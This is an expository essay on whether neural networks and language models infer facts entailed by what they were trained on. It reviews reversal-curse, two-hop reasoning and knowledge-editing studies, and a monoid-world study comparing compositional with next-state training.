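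If Daphne Barrington is the director of a certain film, then the director of that film is Daphne Barrington. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models of the time did not make this inference. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, 30 with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 wordings. The training data also included 30 other facts in both orders, so the model could have learned that a fact stated in one order also holds in the other.

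| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When given a description, all four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million weights to 175 billion, assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set.

As a control, Berglund and colleagues put each fact in the prompt, along with three worked examples of reversal, instead of training GPT-3 on it. All four sizes of the model then reversed 97% to 100% of the facts. GPT-3 could therefore apply the constraint to a fact in its prompt, but not to the same fact when it was stored in the model's weights.

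GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It named the parents of well-known actors 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the child only 33% of the time. For example, it correctly named Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't know how often GPT-4's training text mentioned each pair in each order, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private individuals.

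### Why training does not force the reverse link

Next-token training on a sentence that begins "Daphne Barrington is the director of" rewards a model for predicting the description from the name, but not the name from the description. Berglund and colleagues therefore call the resulting weight update "myopic". The training gives no additional reward for storing the fact in a form the model could use in both directions.

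*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a one-layer network trained on a fact in one direction fails to answer the reverse question. Let W(y, x) be the amount that the name x in a question adds to the score of the answer y. To learn that Alice's husband is Bob, the network needs a high W(Bob, Alice), but a question about Bob's wife uses W(Alice, Bob), a different number. The paper proves that training only on questions about husbands leaves W(Alice, Bob) equal to W(y, Bob) for every other wife y, so the network can only guess.

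Their remedy is to add sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about who is married to whom. They call these sentences an identity bridge. The sentences help because, among the tables W that fit the data, training tends towards one with a small nuclear norm, a quantity that is low when the rows of the table repeat the same pattern. A simplified case with one couple shows the effect:

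| | "Alice" in the question | "Bob" in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Score for answering "Alice" | 1 | x |
| Score for answering "Bob" | 1 | 1 |

The three 1s come from the training sentences, which don't determine x. The table's nuclear norm is √5 (about 2.24) if x is 0, and it reaches its minimum, 2, if x is 1. Training fills in the reverse link because that makes the table simpler. Without the identity sentences, nothing requires the 1s on the diagonal, and the simplest table is zero everywhere except the forward link.

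With x at 1, "Alice" and "Bob" tie as answers to a question about Bob, so the choice between them depends on the word "wife". The proof settles this by assuming that the network represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". The theorem therefore assumes the constraint that links the two relations, and shows how training can make that constraint apply to particular couples.

Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion weights on 100 randomly matched couples. Its accuracy on reversed questions was near zero without the bridge and about 50% with it, and they got similar results for parents and children. The model failed with the plain version of the bridge, often answering that Bob's wife is Bob. The bridge worked only after they reworded it as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each forward fact several times. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names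 were single tokens and 10% when they were three tokens long. It ranged from 12% to 55% depending on weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small.

The reworded sentence is more informative than the plain one because it states the constraint, that "wife" is the inverse of "husband", for one person. The training data included such a sentence for every couple in the test. The model still had to make an inference by substituting Bob for "Alice's husband", but someone who had grasped the constraint would need to see it stated for only a few couples. The experiment refutes the claim that next-token predictors cannot reverse a fact, but it doesn't show that ordinary text teaches them to do so.

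Other remedies change the training more drastically. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact, which comes close to supplying the missing direction. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM and 0% for Llama. GLM learns by filling in gaps in a text, so it sometimes has to predict the earlier part of a sentence from the later part, and its training therefore rewards learning the reverse link.

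### Two facts with a person in the middle

Reversal uses only one fact, but many consequences, such as where someone's spouse was born, need two. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught four models, including GPT-4o, pairs of facts like "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", a made-up city. The two facts were always in separate training examples and stated in the direction the question would need, so the reversal curse could not interfere. For 450 of the 693 pairs, the models also trained on a question combining the two facts and its answer, and they were tested on the other 243.

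All four models could recall the single facts and answered the combined questions well when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the two models whose probabilities the researchers could check, the correct city was no more probable than a city from another question.

The order in which the layers store the facts doesn't seem to explain the failure. A model that answers in one pass has to look up Russ's spouse in an earlier layer than the spouse's birthplace, and training might store the two facts the wrong way round. But if storage were random, this would happen in only about half the cases, so accuracy should still have been around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama 3 by storing the marriages only in its lower layers and the birthplaces only in the layers above, and it still failed.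 Next they trained the activity of a middle layer to encode the spouse. Llama learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

Llama did better than chance at combining two facts when both appeared in the same training document, or in the prompt among ten unrelated pairs. Success with shared documents may not involve any inference, since a model that reads "Russ" shortly before "Showing" can link the two directly. The evidence of inference is clearer when Llama joined an invented fact to a real one. After learning that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, it could sometimes say who created Nadia's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the combined questions, roughly a third of the number its own knowledge allowed.

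Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model fails because its vectors for the middle term may not match across the two facts. It learns to produce "Hay" as an answer in one fact and to respond to "Hay" as part of a question in the other. They were surprised that one real fact made such a difference, and did not explain why. A possible reason is that Scala is a familiar middle term. Pretraining included a lot of text in which the model had to predict "Scala" or use it to predict other words, whereas "Hay" appeared only in a few dozen artificial sentences. An experimenter could test this by teaching a model two invented facts that share a familiar middle term, such as Nadia's taste for Scala and a fictitious mascot for the language.

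### How a stored fact becomes usable

A model can memorise a fact and still fail to answer questions about it. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes a model that learned invented biographies with over 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, it could answer almost no questions about the other half. Models did better on these questions when the pretraining data restated the biographies in varied ways.

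Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, explain what a model needs in order to use a fact it has learned. Suppose a model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo and must then complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak". What they call the informative parts of the network store the new fact as changes to their weights. Upstream parts turn the prompt into a signal that retrieves the fact, and downstream parts turn "Tokyo" into "Japanese". If pretraining has already built the upstream and downstream parts, fine-tuning has to change only the informative ones.

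The new fact can also be the second step of the inference. A model that learns that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo should be able to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers, on facts of both kinds while keeping some layers fixed. The table gives the right answer's average rank among the possible answers to the combined question, where 0 is best.

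| Layers kept fixed | New fact is the first step | New fact is the second step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | 9.25 | 9.50 |

In the first three rows, the model recalled the new facts themselves perfectly. It could store a fact in either set of layers, but a fact stored in the late layers became available too late to serve as the first step, and one stored in the early layers was of little use as the second. A network of this kind needs more than one copy of a fact to use it in different positions, whereas in the puzzle of the four seats, one statement of a clue was enough for every inference. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* also distinguishes two routes, one that adds information while the network processes a name and one that retrieves it just before the answer, and finds that some facts need both.

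Feng and colleagues propose that the upstream and downstream parts form when a model is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. To test this, they paired each city with a random animal and invented two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained models on such facts and their implications, taught them new "dax" facts about other people, and tested whether they could infer the matching "wug" facts. The models could do this when the original facts came before their implications or were mixed with them, but did much less well when all the implications came first, although they learned the training sentences in every case. A model can use John Doe's city to predict the tiger only if it has already stored the city, and otherwise has to memorise the tiger.

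To isolate what the model had learned from the implications, they then took the change in its weights during that stage and added it to a copy that had learned different cities for the same people. The average rank of the implications that followed from the new cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13. When the added change came from a model that had trained on the implications without the facts, the rank was 8.38. The successful change behaves much like a constraint, because combining it with a different set of facts yields that set's consequences. The separation wasn't complete, since the altered model also favoured some of the original animals. Feng and colleagues also warn that fine-tuned facts often generalise only at certain learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights).

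*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which support further inferences, from "inert" ones, which a model can only recall. One test trains a model to answer "crab" for Paris, then checks whether it gives the same answer for Munich. A linear readout's success at finding the relevant facts before fine-tuning predicted such generalisation better than the model's ability to recall them did. How a network encodes facts therefore seems to affect which consequences it can draw from them.

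### Changing one fact and checking its neighbours

Knowledge editing alters selected weights so that a model gives a new answer to one question. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the answers to related questions change too. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas, the model should then include Prince among Nicholas's siblings, even when the question uses another name for Nicholas. The paper counted only edits that had worked and only tests that relied on facts the model could recall before the edit. The table gives GPT-2's accuracy after edits by three methods.

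| What the question requires | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A logical rule, such as "siblings are mutual" | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| The edited fact, then another fact | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Another fact, then the edited fact | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |

Average accuracy over all the models and tests was between 38% and 66%. This makes the methods look better than they are, because it includes tests of whether the edit also holds under another name for the same person, where accuracy was always above 86%.

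Cohen and colleagues also tried starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact, without changing the weights. With Llama, this scored 29 percentage points higher on average than ROME. GPT-3 averaged between 78% and 90%, but only 31% to 69% on logical rules, partly because it often gave no answer. So putting a fact in the prompt did not guarantee that the model would draw its consequences either.

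Edits also raise a difficulty that new facts don't, because there can be more than one consistent way to revise the model's other facts. If an edit makes Nicholas Prince's full brother, the two must have the same mother, so the mother recorded for one of them has to change, but the constraint doesn't determine whose. The test requires Prince's mother to stay the same. That is a reasonable convention for revising beliefs, but a model that changed Prince's mother instead would be marked wrong even though it remained coherent.

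In most of the failures Cohen and colleagues examined, the model stopped giving the old answer but gave a wrong one or none. This suggests the editing method had damaged something. The findings of Feng and colleagues point to another reason for failure. ROME changes the weights in one part of the network, and a fact stored there is available for only some inferences.

Later tests confirm the gap but don't measure it well. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) found scores up to 24% lower on consequences than on the edited facts. But it reports results for GPT-2 models that did badly even on the edited facts, and some of its rules have exceptions, such as the rule that spouses have the same citizenship. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports scores of 33% and 50% on logical rules for two models that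 generate text by filling in masked words, but these scores come from only nine and eight edits. *PropMEND* (2025) is more promising. It trains a second network to make edits whose consequences also hold. This substantially improved accuracy on questions whose answers were not in the edit, so at least part of the problem lay in the older editing methods.

### Facts that no training example states

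In all these experiments, the training data state the fact and leave out a consequence. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) instead gave a model only consequences and asked for the fact behind them. It fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and "City 50337", which was Paris. Each example had the form "The distance between City 50337 and Sydney is 16,900 km", with some noise added, and none of the known cities was within 2,000 km of Paris.

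Locating the hidden city is a constraint problem. One distance places it somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second circle usually cuts the first at two points, and a third distance rules out one of them. The model named the city correctly 56% of the time, averaged over five hidden cities. Identifying a local food requires a further step from the city to its cuisine, and the model assigned a 57% probability to the right food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

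Other tasks gave similar results. GPT-3.5 was trained on inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. If the function divided by 3 and rounded down, for example, an input of 19 was paired with an output of 6. After training, the model could often write the function in code and find an input that would produce a given output. Models trained on individual flips of a biased coin gave information about the bias that no single flip contains. GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the examples in its prompt and no written reasoning than it did after fine-tuning, so it probably worked out the hidden fact during training rather than while answering.

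A model can identify Paris from distances but can't reverse a sentence about a film director. One difference is that the hidden facts were already familiar. Pretraining had taught the model how far Paris is from Sydney, so fine-tuning could plausibly have reduced the error by making the model's internal vector for "City 50337" resemble the one for Paris, though the experiment didn't test this. Everything the model knew about Paris would then apply to the new name. The model had no such prior knowledge to draw on when it learned an arbitrary link between an invented person and an invented film. *Connecting the Dots* similarly suggests that models could invert functions because the functions were simple and the models had seen inversion before.

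The ability was also unreliable. GPT-3.5 struggled with more complicated functions, and when it applied one learned function to the result of another, its accuracy was only 6 percentage points above the baseline. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks on which the two models were compared.

### Which failures count against the constraint account

The reversal curse is mainly evidence about one way of training. Models trained with a different objective don't show it, and GPT-3 itself reversed facts in the prompt almost perfectly, so it had the constraint. But the curse does rule out the view that a model keeps one store of facts and applies its constraints to all of them. Fine-tuning on small sets of facts cannot fully explain the curse, because Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found the same failure in models they trained from scratch on invented data. The editing results are even weaker evidence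 about the models, since an edit can fail because it damages the network or changes only one of several copies of a fact.

The two-hop results are the hardest to reconcile with the account as a description of current models. Balesni and colleagues used ordinary training, stated the facts in the direction the inference needed, and gave the models hundreds of worked examples, but GPT-4o still answered at chance. Even when one of the two facts was real, Llama missed most of the available conclusions. A defender can say that these models hold the constraints and propagate them badly, but propagation is a large part of what the account requires of a world model.

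There is also evidence against the sceptical view that a model learns only a collection of rules tied to familiar questions. A model identified City 50337 although no training example gave the city's real name, and the weight change that Feng and colleagues moved between models produced implications that neither model had trained on. The evidence fits a model that draws some consequences of what is in its weights, mainly where pretraining has already given it a way to get from one fact to the next.

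Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and Ma and colleagues' model was very small, so the leading models of 2026 remain largely untested. A decisive experiment would build the test into the pretraining of a large model. The researchers would invent a relation and its inverse, describe thousands of people in varied documents that use both, and leave out one direction for a few people chosen at random. They would do the same for chains of two facts, and make sure most facts appear before their consequences. After training, they would ask the model for the missing facts without letting it write out intermediate steps, and then ask again with the known facts in the prompt.

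If the model supplied the missing facts without help from the prompt, the failures reported so far would be due to small or artificial training sets. If it needed the facts it was trained on repeated in the prompt, it would have the constraints but be unable to apply them to its memory. If it failed with and without those facts in the prompt, even though it could reverse and chain the facts it had practised, the sceptic's explanation would be better.

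## Experiments in which constraints determine the missing facts

Outsiders can't tell exactly which facts were in GPT-4o's training data, or how often they appeared, so its failure to draw a conclusion has several possible explanations. Detkov and Thomson removed most of this uncertainty by training networks on artificial worlds small enough for the researchers to work out which missing facts follow from the observed ones. Their September 2026 study is the most direct test of the constraint account so far. The networks have to learn a constraint from examples and then use it to supply facts that no example states.

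### States, actions and entailed steps

Each world is a set of numbered states with a few actions. From each state, each action leads to exactly one state. The transition (2, left, 1), for example, means that going left from state 2 leads to state 1. Joining two sequences of actions gives another sequence, and the empty sequence changes nothing. Mathematicians call such a system a monoid, hence the name monoid worlds.

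A constraint in a monoid world is an equality between two sequences of actions. It holds if both sequences lead to the same state from every starting point. For example, a world might have four states, numbered 0 to 3, which could be the four directions a person can face. Right adds 1 to the state and left subtracts 1, wrapping around between 3 and 0. Going left and then right equals doing nothing, and so does going left four times.

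If the training data contain (2, left, 1) but not (1, right, 2), the missing transition follows, because going left from 2 and then right has to end at 2.

In a world this small, a solver could also find the answer by elimination. If the action "right" never leads to the same state from two starting points, and the other three transitions lead to 0, 1 and 3, the missing one must lead to 2. The main experiments used 1,024 states and withheld 10% of one action's transitions, so elimination would still leave about a hundred candidates. The researchers also made the actions random apart from the constraint, so that a solver could not infer the answer from the state numbers, and they rejected worlds that also satisfied other short constraints.

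### Hiding the state in the middle

Both training methods use the same paths through observed transitions, and in both the network has to predict every state after the first, but the inputs differ. For the path that starts at 2 and goes left twice, the inputs are as follows.

| State to predict | Next-state training | Compositional training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, left | 2, left |
| 0 | 2, left, 1, left | 2, left, left |

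In next-state training, the network can predict 0 from the last state and the last action, so a lookup table of transitions is enough. In compositional training, the 1 is missing from the input, so the network has to combine the two actions. It still learns that left leads from 2 to 1, because 1 is the first thing it has to predict. All the tests are single steps, such as where right leads from 1, so neither method gains an advantage by practising the test format.

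Guu, Miller and Liang (2015), in *Traversing Knowledge Graphs in Vector Space*, introduced compositional training for databases of facts. They trained models to follow chains such as "the location of Tad Lincoln's parents" without naming the parents. This also reduced the models' error in guessing single facts missing from the database by up to 43%. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) later identified how showing a network the correct steps during training can harm planning. A network given the correct route so far can fit most of the training data by continuing from the latest step, and it may never learn how to choose the first step.

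Detkov and Thomson tested both methods on transformers and three older or alternative designs. The table gives average accuracy on the missing transitions after training on two-step paths.

| Constraint | Meaning | Compositional | Next-state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Left then right returns to the start | 99.4% | 0.5% |
| Commutative | Forward then right equals right then forward | 99.9% | 0.7% |
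| Composition | A then B equals a third action, C | 88.8% | 0.1% |
| Periodicity | A four times returns to the start | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Copy | A and B do the same thing | 100% | 100% |

On the first three constraints, compositional training averaged 96% and next-state training did no better than chance. Next-state transformers still failed in the inverse world when the researchers gave them 17 times as many weights, eight times as many states and twice as much training. They fitted every observed transition perfectly, so their training scores did not show that anything was missing.

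When a network got an action wrong, its answer was often the result of another action in the same state. In the four-state world, this would mean answering that right leads from 1 to 0, because left does. Such answers made up 64% of the errors after next-state training and 36% after compositional training. The networks behaved as if two actions were the same, although the training data contradicted this at almost every state.

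Compositional networks did not infer the missing transitions immediately either. A transformer in the inverse world fitted all the observed transitions after 1,200 training steps, but needed about 16,000 to get half of the missing ones right. An experimenter who stopped training when the network fitted the observed transitions would have concluded that it had only memorised them. The networks also needed many examples. In the composition world, accuracy was 2% when 31 observed transitions illustrated the constraint, 24% with 256 and 93% with 922. A person who saw 31 cases of "A then B equals C" and no exceptions would probably have guessed the rule.

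### Why the hidden state makes a difference

A simpler model with the same pattern of successes and failures suggests why the training method matters so much. The model gives each state s a vector xₛ of 32 numbers and each action a matrix M, a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another. To predict where the action left leads from s, the model multiplies xₛ by the matrix for left. Another matrix, U, turns the result into a score for every state.

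Under compositional training, the argument goes as follows.

1. Suppose left leads from u to v, and some action b leads from v to w. On the two-step path, the model has to predict w from U M_b M_L xᵤ. On a path that starts at v, it has to predict w from U M_b xᵥ.
2. The two calculations have the same target, and replacing both results with their average would lower the training error. Training therefore tends to make them agree, which they do if M_L xᵤ = xᵥ. Going left from u then produces the same vector as starting at v.
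3. If this holds for every observed transition, going left and then right from u gives M_R M_L xᵤ = xᵤ. There are far more states than the 32 dimensions of their vectors, so M_R M_L can leave all these vectors unchanged only if it leaves every vector unchanged. The constraint is now a relation between two actions and no longer depends on particular states.
4. Because the model has seen (2, left, 1), x₁ = M_L x₂. For the missing transition it computes M_R x₁ = M_R M_L x₂ = x₂. This is the vector it produces for other transitions into 2, so it answers 2.

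Detkov and Thomson call the agreement in step 2 a shared state representation. Nothing in next-state training similarly pushes the network to link the vector that an action produces with the vector for the state it leads to. The transition (2, left, 1) trains the input vector for 2 and the part of U that scores state 1, but the missing transition depends on the input vector for 1 and the part of U that scores state 2. The reversal curse in a one-layer network has much the same cause.

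In the four-state world, a model can get every one-step answer right and still get two-step paths wrong. Suppose the model places the states at equal distances round a circle, so that right is a quarter turn in one direction and left a quarter turn in the other. Adding a further quarter turn to the right to both actions changes none of the one-step answers if U undoes this turn before it scores the states. But left is now no turn and right is a half turn, so going left and then right no longer returns to the start. Next-state training cannot distinguish the two versions, while compositional training penalises the altered one for its wrong answers on two-step paths.

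Measurements on the trained models fit this explanation. In the inverse world, the cosine between M_R M_L and the identity matrix was 0.87 after compositional training and 0.00 after next-state training. But the argument doesn't prove that training must reach this arrangement, because step 2 identifies only a tendency.

It also can't fully explain why next-state training fails, because networks sometimes develop structure that their training score doesn't require. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on the individual links of a large graph of paths that all branch from one point. The vectors for the two ends of a path became closer to each other than the vectors for ends of different paths, though no training example linked the two ends. They showed that a plain lookup table would have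 fitted the links equally well, and that training finds one sooner.

Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, found that whether a network learns a world's layout from single links depends on the world's shape. Their transformers also memorised the links perfectly. The correlation between distance in the world and distance between vectors was 0.63 for networks of local links with a few random long ones, but only 0.04 for simple chains and loops. A network can therefore learn something about the layout of some worlds from single links, but this is a lower standard than inferring missing links. In their large path-finding task, Noroozizadeh and colleagues had to train on each link in both directions.

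If the shared representation is what matters, hiding the intermediate states may not be the only way to get it. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* leaves every token visible but also trains the network to predict its own next internal state, which comes close to requiring M_L xᵤ = xᵥ directly. Training a network this way on a monoid world would show whether the states have to be hidden.

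### Why periodicity failed

Transformers trained compositionally got none of the missing transitions right when the constraint was periodicity. This held for cycles of three, four or five states, for paths long enough to go all the way round, and with ten times as much training. Yet the algebra is no harder than before. If the matrix for A satisfies M_A⁴ = I, where I is the identity matrix, three observed steps round a cycle determine the fourth.

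Detkov and Thomson traced the problem to the shared representation. If A is the only action and the step from state 3 to state 0 is missing, the network is never trained to take 3 as an input or to predict 0, and the question requires both. A second action, B, can provide this training, but in the original worlds B was an arbitrary rearrangement of all the states, so A and B together could take any pair of states to any other pair. In such a world, a shared representation that distinguishes all the states needs about as many dimensions as there are states. That meant over a thousand dimensions, and the networks had 64.

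A transformer got 99.3% of the missing transitions right when the researchers replaced B with an action that does nothing, and 96.2% when they replaced it with one that commutes with A. Neither replacement entails the missing transitions, so the network still had to use periodicity. The inverse constraint could fail in the same way. When the researchers added an arbitrary third action and made it the only one that gave practice with the relevant states, the transformers recovered none of the missing transitions.

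This is a more serious limitation than the word "periodicity" suggests, because real domains contain many relations that don't commute. For example, the doctor of a person's employer is rarely the employer of that person's doctor. If every unrelated relation makes a shared representation harder to fit, networks may handle constraints well only where they have plenty of dimensions or where the domain is unusually regular. The results from the composition world are somewhat reassuring. A and B were unrelated there too, but the linear model still recovered 75% of the missing transitions. Its representation hardly extended to those transitions (a cosine of 0.34), though the equation between the actions held closely (0.94).

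### Rooms and scanned homes

In a simulated room, an agent that steps forward and then right reaches the same place as one that steps right and then forward, unless it hits an obstacle. Detkov and Thomson trained transformers to predict the image after each step and tested them on steps left out of training, away from obstacles. Next-state training reached 50% on inverse steps and 51% on commutative ones, but a program that just shifted the pixels of the current image and picked the closest match scored 41% and 44%. When they replaced the images with arbitrary state numbers, next-state accuracy fell to zero. Compositional training reached 83% and 93% with images, and 94% and 98% with numbers, so its accuracy didn't depend on visual similarity.

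They repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with a network of 174 million weights and scans of 12 real homes in which the agent could also turn. From images, compositional training averaged 66% across five types of constraint, and next-state training averaged 13%. Compositional accuracy from images was 98% on a rule about how turning changes the effect of a step, but 51% on undoing a step. Periodicity worked here, at 46%, presumably because turning left and turning right commute.

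### Language models and family trees

For language models, the two methods correspond to two ways of writing a sentence. "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" names the person in the middle, while "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" omits her. The researchers took real family relations from Wikidata, a public database, and gave the people new names. They fine-tuned four models with up to 4 billion weights and asked about relations left out of the training text. When the text named the middle person, average accuracy was 1% on inverse relations (successor and predecessor) and composition (a parent's parent is a grandparent). When the text omitted the middle person, average accuracy was 45% on inverse relations and 73% on composition.

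In a larger test, they put the family relations into short biographies and trained models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. The models that read the compositional sentences correctly answered 81% of questions about unstated grandparents, while the others answered almost none correctly. Accuracy fell from 87–90% with about 1,000 people to 73–75% with about 4,000.

The 81% overstates how much the models inferred. A compositional biography might say who someone's mother's father was, and the test then asked for that person's maternal grandfather, so the model had already read the answer in other words. It had to learn that the two descriptions are equivalent, which is a constraint, but it didn't have to find the mother and then look up her father. The biographies that named the mother also contained the answer, so its presence doesn't explain the difference between the methods.

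Detkov and Thomson measured the effect of this shortcut in a monoid world. For each missing C transition, they removed the path from the same start to the same end by A and then B. A compositional transformer's accuracy fell from 92% to 50%, and a next-state transformer stayed at zero. The shortcut therefore explains much, but not all, of the success. They didn't run this control on language models, so the result doesn't overturn Balesni and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o could not combine two newly learned facts from separate documents.

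Neither way of writing the constraint worked for parent and child. If Bram is Dana's parent, then Dana is Bram's child, so the missing fact is entailed. But Bram may have other children (parents in the data had 2.5 on average), so going from Dana to a parent and then to a child may lead to Dana's sister. The constraint "parent then child returns to the start" is only sometimes true, even though the logical rule behind it has no exceptions.

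To check that branching was responsible, the researchers built family trees in which each parent had one child and, with a chosen probability, a second.

| Chance of a second child | Accuracy on missing relations |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99% |
| 10% | 63% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 75% or more | 3% or less |

They also added random false children to a tree without branches, enough to break the inverse constraint just as often. Accuracy fell by about as much (to 53% instead of 63%, for instance). Randomness alone doesn't cause the drop. In worlds where actions sometimes had unintended results but the constraint still held for the probabilities, compositional networks ranked the right state as most probable at least 99% of the time.

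This fits poorly with the older form of the constraint account. A soft constraint that holds nine times out of ten should give the right answer most of the time, and in the 1986 room network a few exceptions would only have lowered a weight. These networks were much more sensitive to exceptions. They also seem unable to use the exact rule that relates parents to children, perhaps because it concerns sets of people and can't be written as an equality between two paths.

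### Planning through unseen steps

A network that can infer missing transitions should also be able to use them. Detkov and Thomson set goals within four actions of the start, chosen so that every shortest route included a transition missing from training. The score for each goal was the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route the agent took, or zero if the agent never reached it.

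Route searches in the compositional network scored an average of 0.97 in the inverse world and 0.99 in the commutative world, compared with 0.05 and 0.25 for next-state networks. In a scanned home, the next-state network's false transitions made a planner reach fewer goals than it would have with no predictions. The planner that used the network's predictions failed to reach 40% of the goals, while one that used only the observed transitions failed to reach 4%, since it could usually find a longer route.

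The researchers then trained a separate program to choose actions from the network's internal vectors, training it only on goals that it could reach optimally through observed transitions. The program scored 0.75 on the test goals with vectors from compositional networks and 0.23 with vectors from next-state networks. The best possible score without the missing transitions was 0.26. The program never used the network's predictions, so the inferred transitions must have affected how the state vectors are arranged.

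Compositional training also helped on published benchmarks, where it reduced the error of a five-day weather forecast by 42%. This is weaker evidence about constraints, because the forecasting program repeatedly uses its own predictions as input, so training it to predict two steps ahead would help whether or not it had learned any constraint.

### How many rounds of inference?

All the missing transitions so far followed from observed ones in a single round. The commutative world also allows longer derivations. Suppose the observed transitions include (1, forward, 0), (0, right, 2) and (1, right, 3). Going forward and then right from 1 leads to 2, so going right and then forward must lead there too. Going right from 1 leads to 3, so going forward from 3 must lead to 2.

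This conclusion can support another. Suppose right also leads from 2 to 4 and from 3 to 5. Going forward and then right from 3 leads through 2 to 4, so going right and then forward from 3 must also end at 4. Since right leads from 3 to 5, forward must lead from 5 to 4.

| Transition | How it is known | Proof depth |
|---|---|---|
| (1, forward, 0) | Observed | – |
| (3, forward, 2) | From observed transitions | 1 |
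| (5, forward, 4) | From observed transitions and (3, forward, 2) | 2 |

Proof depth is the minimum number of these rounds needed to reach the answer, so the last row has a depth of 2 only if no other set of observed transitions gives the answer in fewer rounds.

Detkov and Thomson built commutative worlds with missing transitions at depths from 1 to 8 and trained transformers on them for 1.5 million steps. With two-step paths, accuracy was 95% at depth 1, 49% at depth 2, 15% at depth 3, 5% at depth 4 and no better than chance at greater depths. Errors carried over from the earlier round can't account for this drop. In the example, the depth-2 conclusion rests on one inferred premise. If the network inferred that premise 95% of the time and then drew the conclusion correctly 95% of the time, accuracy at depth 2 would be about 90% rather than 49%.

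Training on longer paths improved accuracy. With three steps, accuracy rose by 43 percentage points at depth 2 and by an average of 19 points at depths 3 to 8. A fourth step added another 14 points on average at depths 3 to 8. But a longer path also contains more states to predict, so some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than from the length itself.

The networks learned the shallower conclusions first. With paths of four steps, they reached half of their final accuracy after 26,000 training steps at depth 1, 50,000 at depth 2, 102,000 at depth 3 and 236,000 at depth 4. Shallower conclusions may simply be easier, so the researchers also tested whether deeper conclusions depend on them. They examined 150 saved copies from each training run. Whenever a copy got a missing transition right, they checked whether it also got right the missing transitions needed to derive it.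 In only 3% of correct inferences, the copy got at least one of these wrong. The figure was 11% when they shuffled transitions of the same depth, which preserves the timing but breaks the connections.

The comparison suggests that networks build on their earlier inferences, but it shows only a correlation. Some parts of a world may be easier to learn than others, and a premise and its conclusion tend to lie in the same part. Shuffling would break that connection too. The rounds also happen over tens of thousands of training steps, not while the network answers a question. In Smolensky's circuit network, by contrast, later conclusions took longer to settle within a single run.

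Other experiments also find that longer chains of facts are harder to learn. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small language models to answer questions that require chaining two, three or four facts, without writing out the intermediate steps. The training data the models needed grew exponentially with the number of facts, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly.

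Larger models can combine more facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, a LessWrong post from January 2026, reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of questions that required two facts and 34% of those that required three, but hardly any that required four. By September, according to *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, OpenAI's model could combine roughly four or five. These tests use facts that the models learned in pretraining, whereas a transition at depth 4 depends on several facts that the network never saw. Still, they show that we can't infer the limits of large models from the drop after depth 1 in a four-layer transformer.

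The September post's author suspects that reusing the same layers in a loop is especially good for this kind of inference. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) studies such networks, including whether they can follow longer chains than they were trained on. A network that applied one round of constraints on each pass could plausibly propagate them further, and it would somewhat resemble the settling networks of 1986.

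### What each view can claim

The best evidence for the constraint account is the comparison between training methods. Two networks fitted the same transitions perfectly, and one of them also gave the right answer for nearly all the transitions that followed logically. The account also predicts which missing facts a network with the constraint should get right, and that these facts should become harder as proof depth increases.

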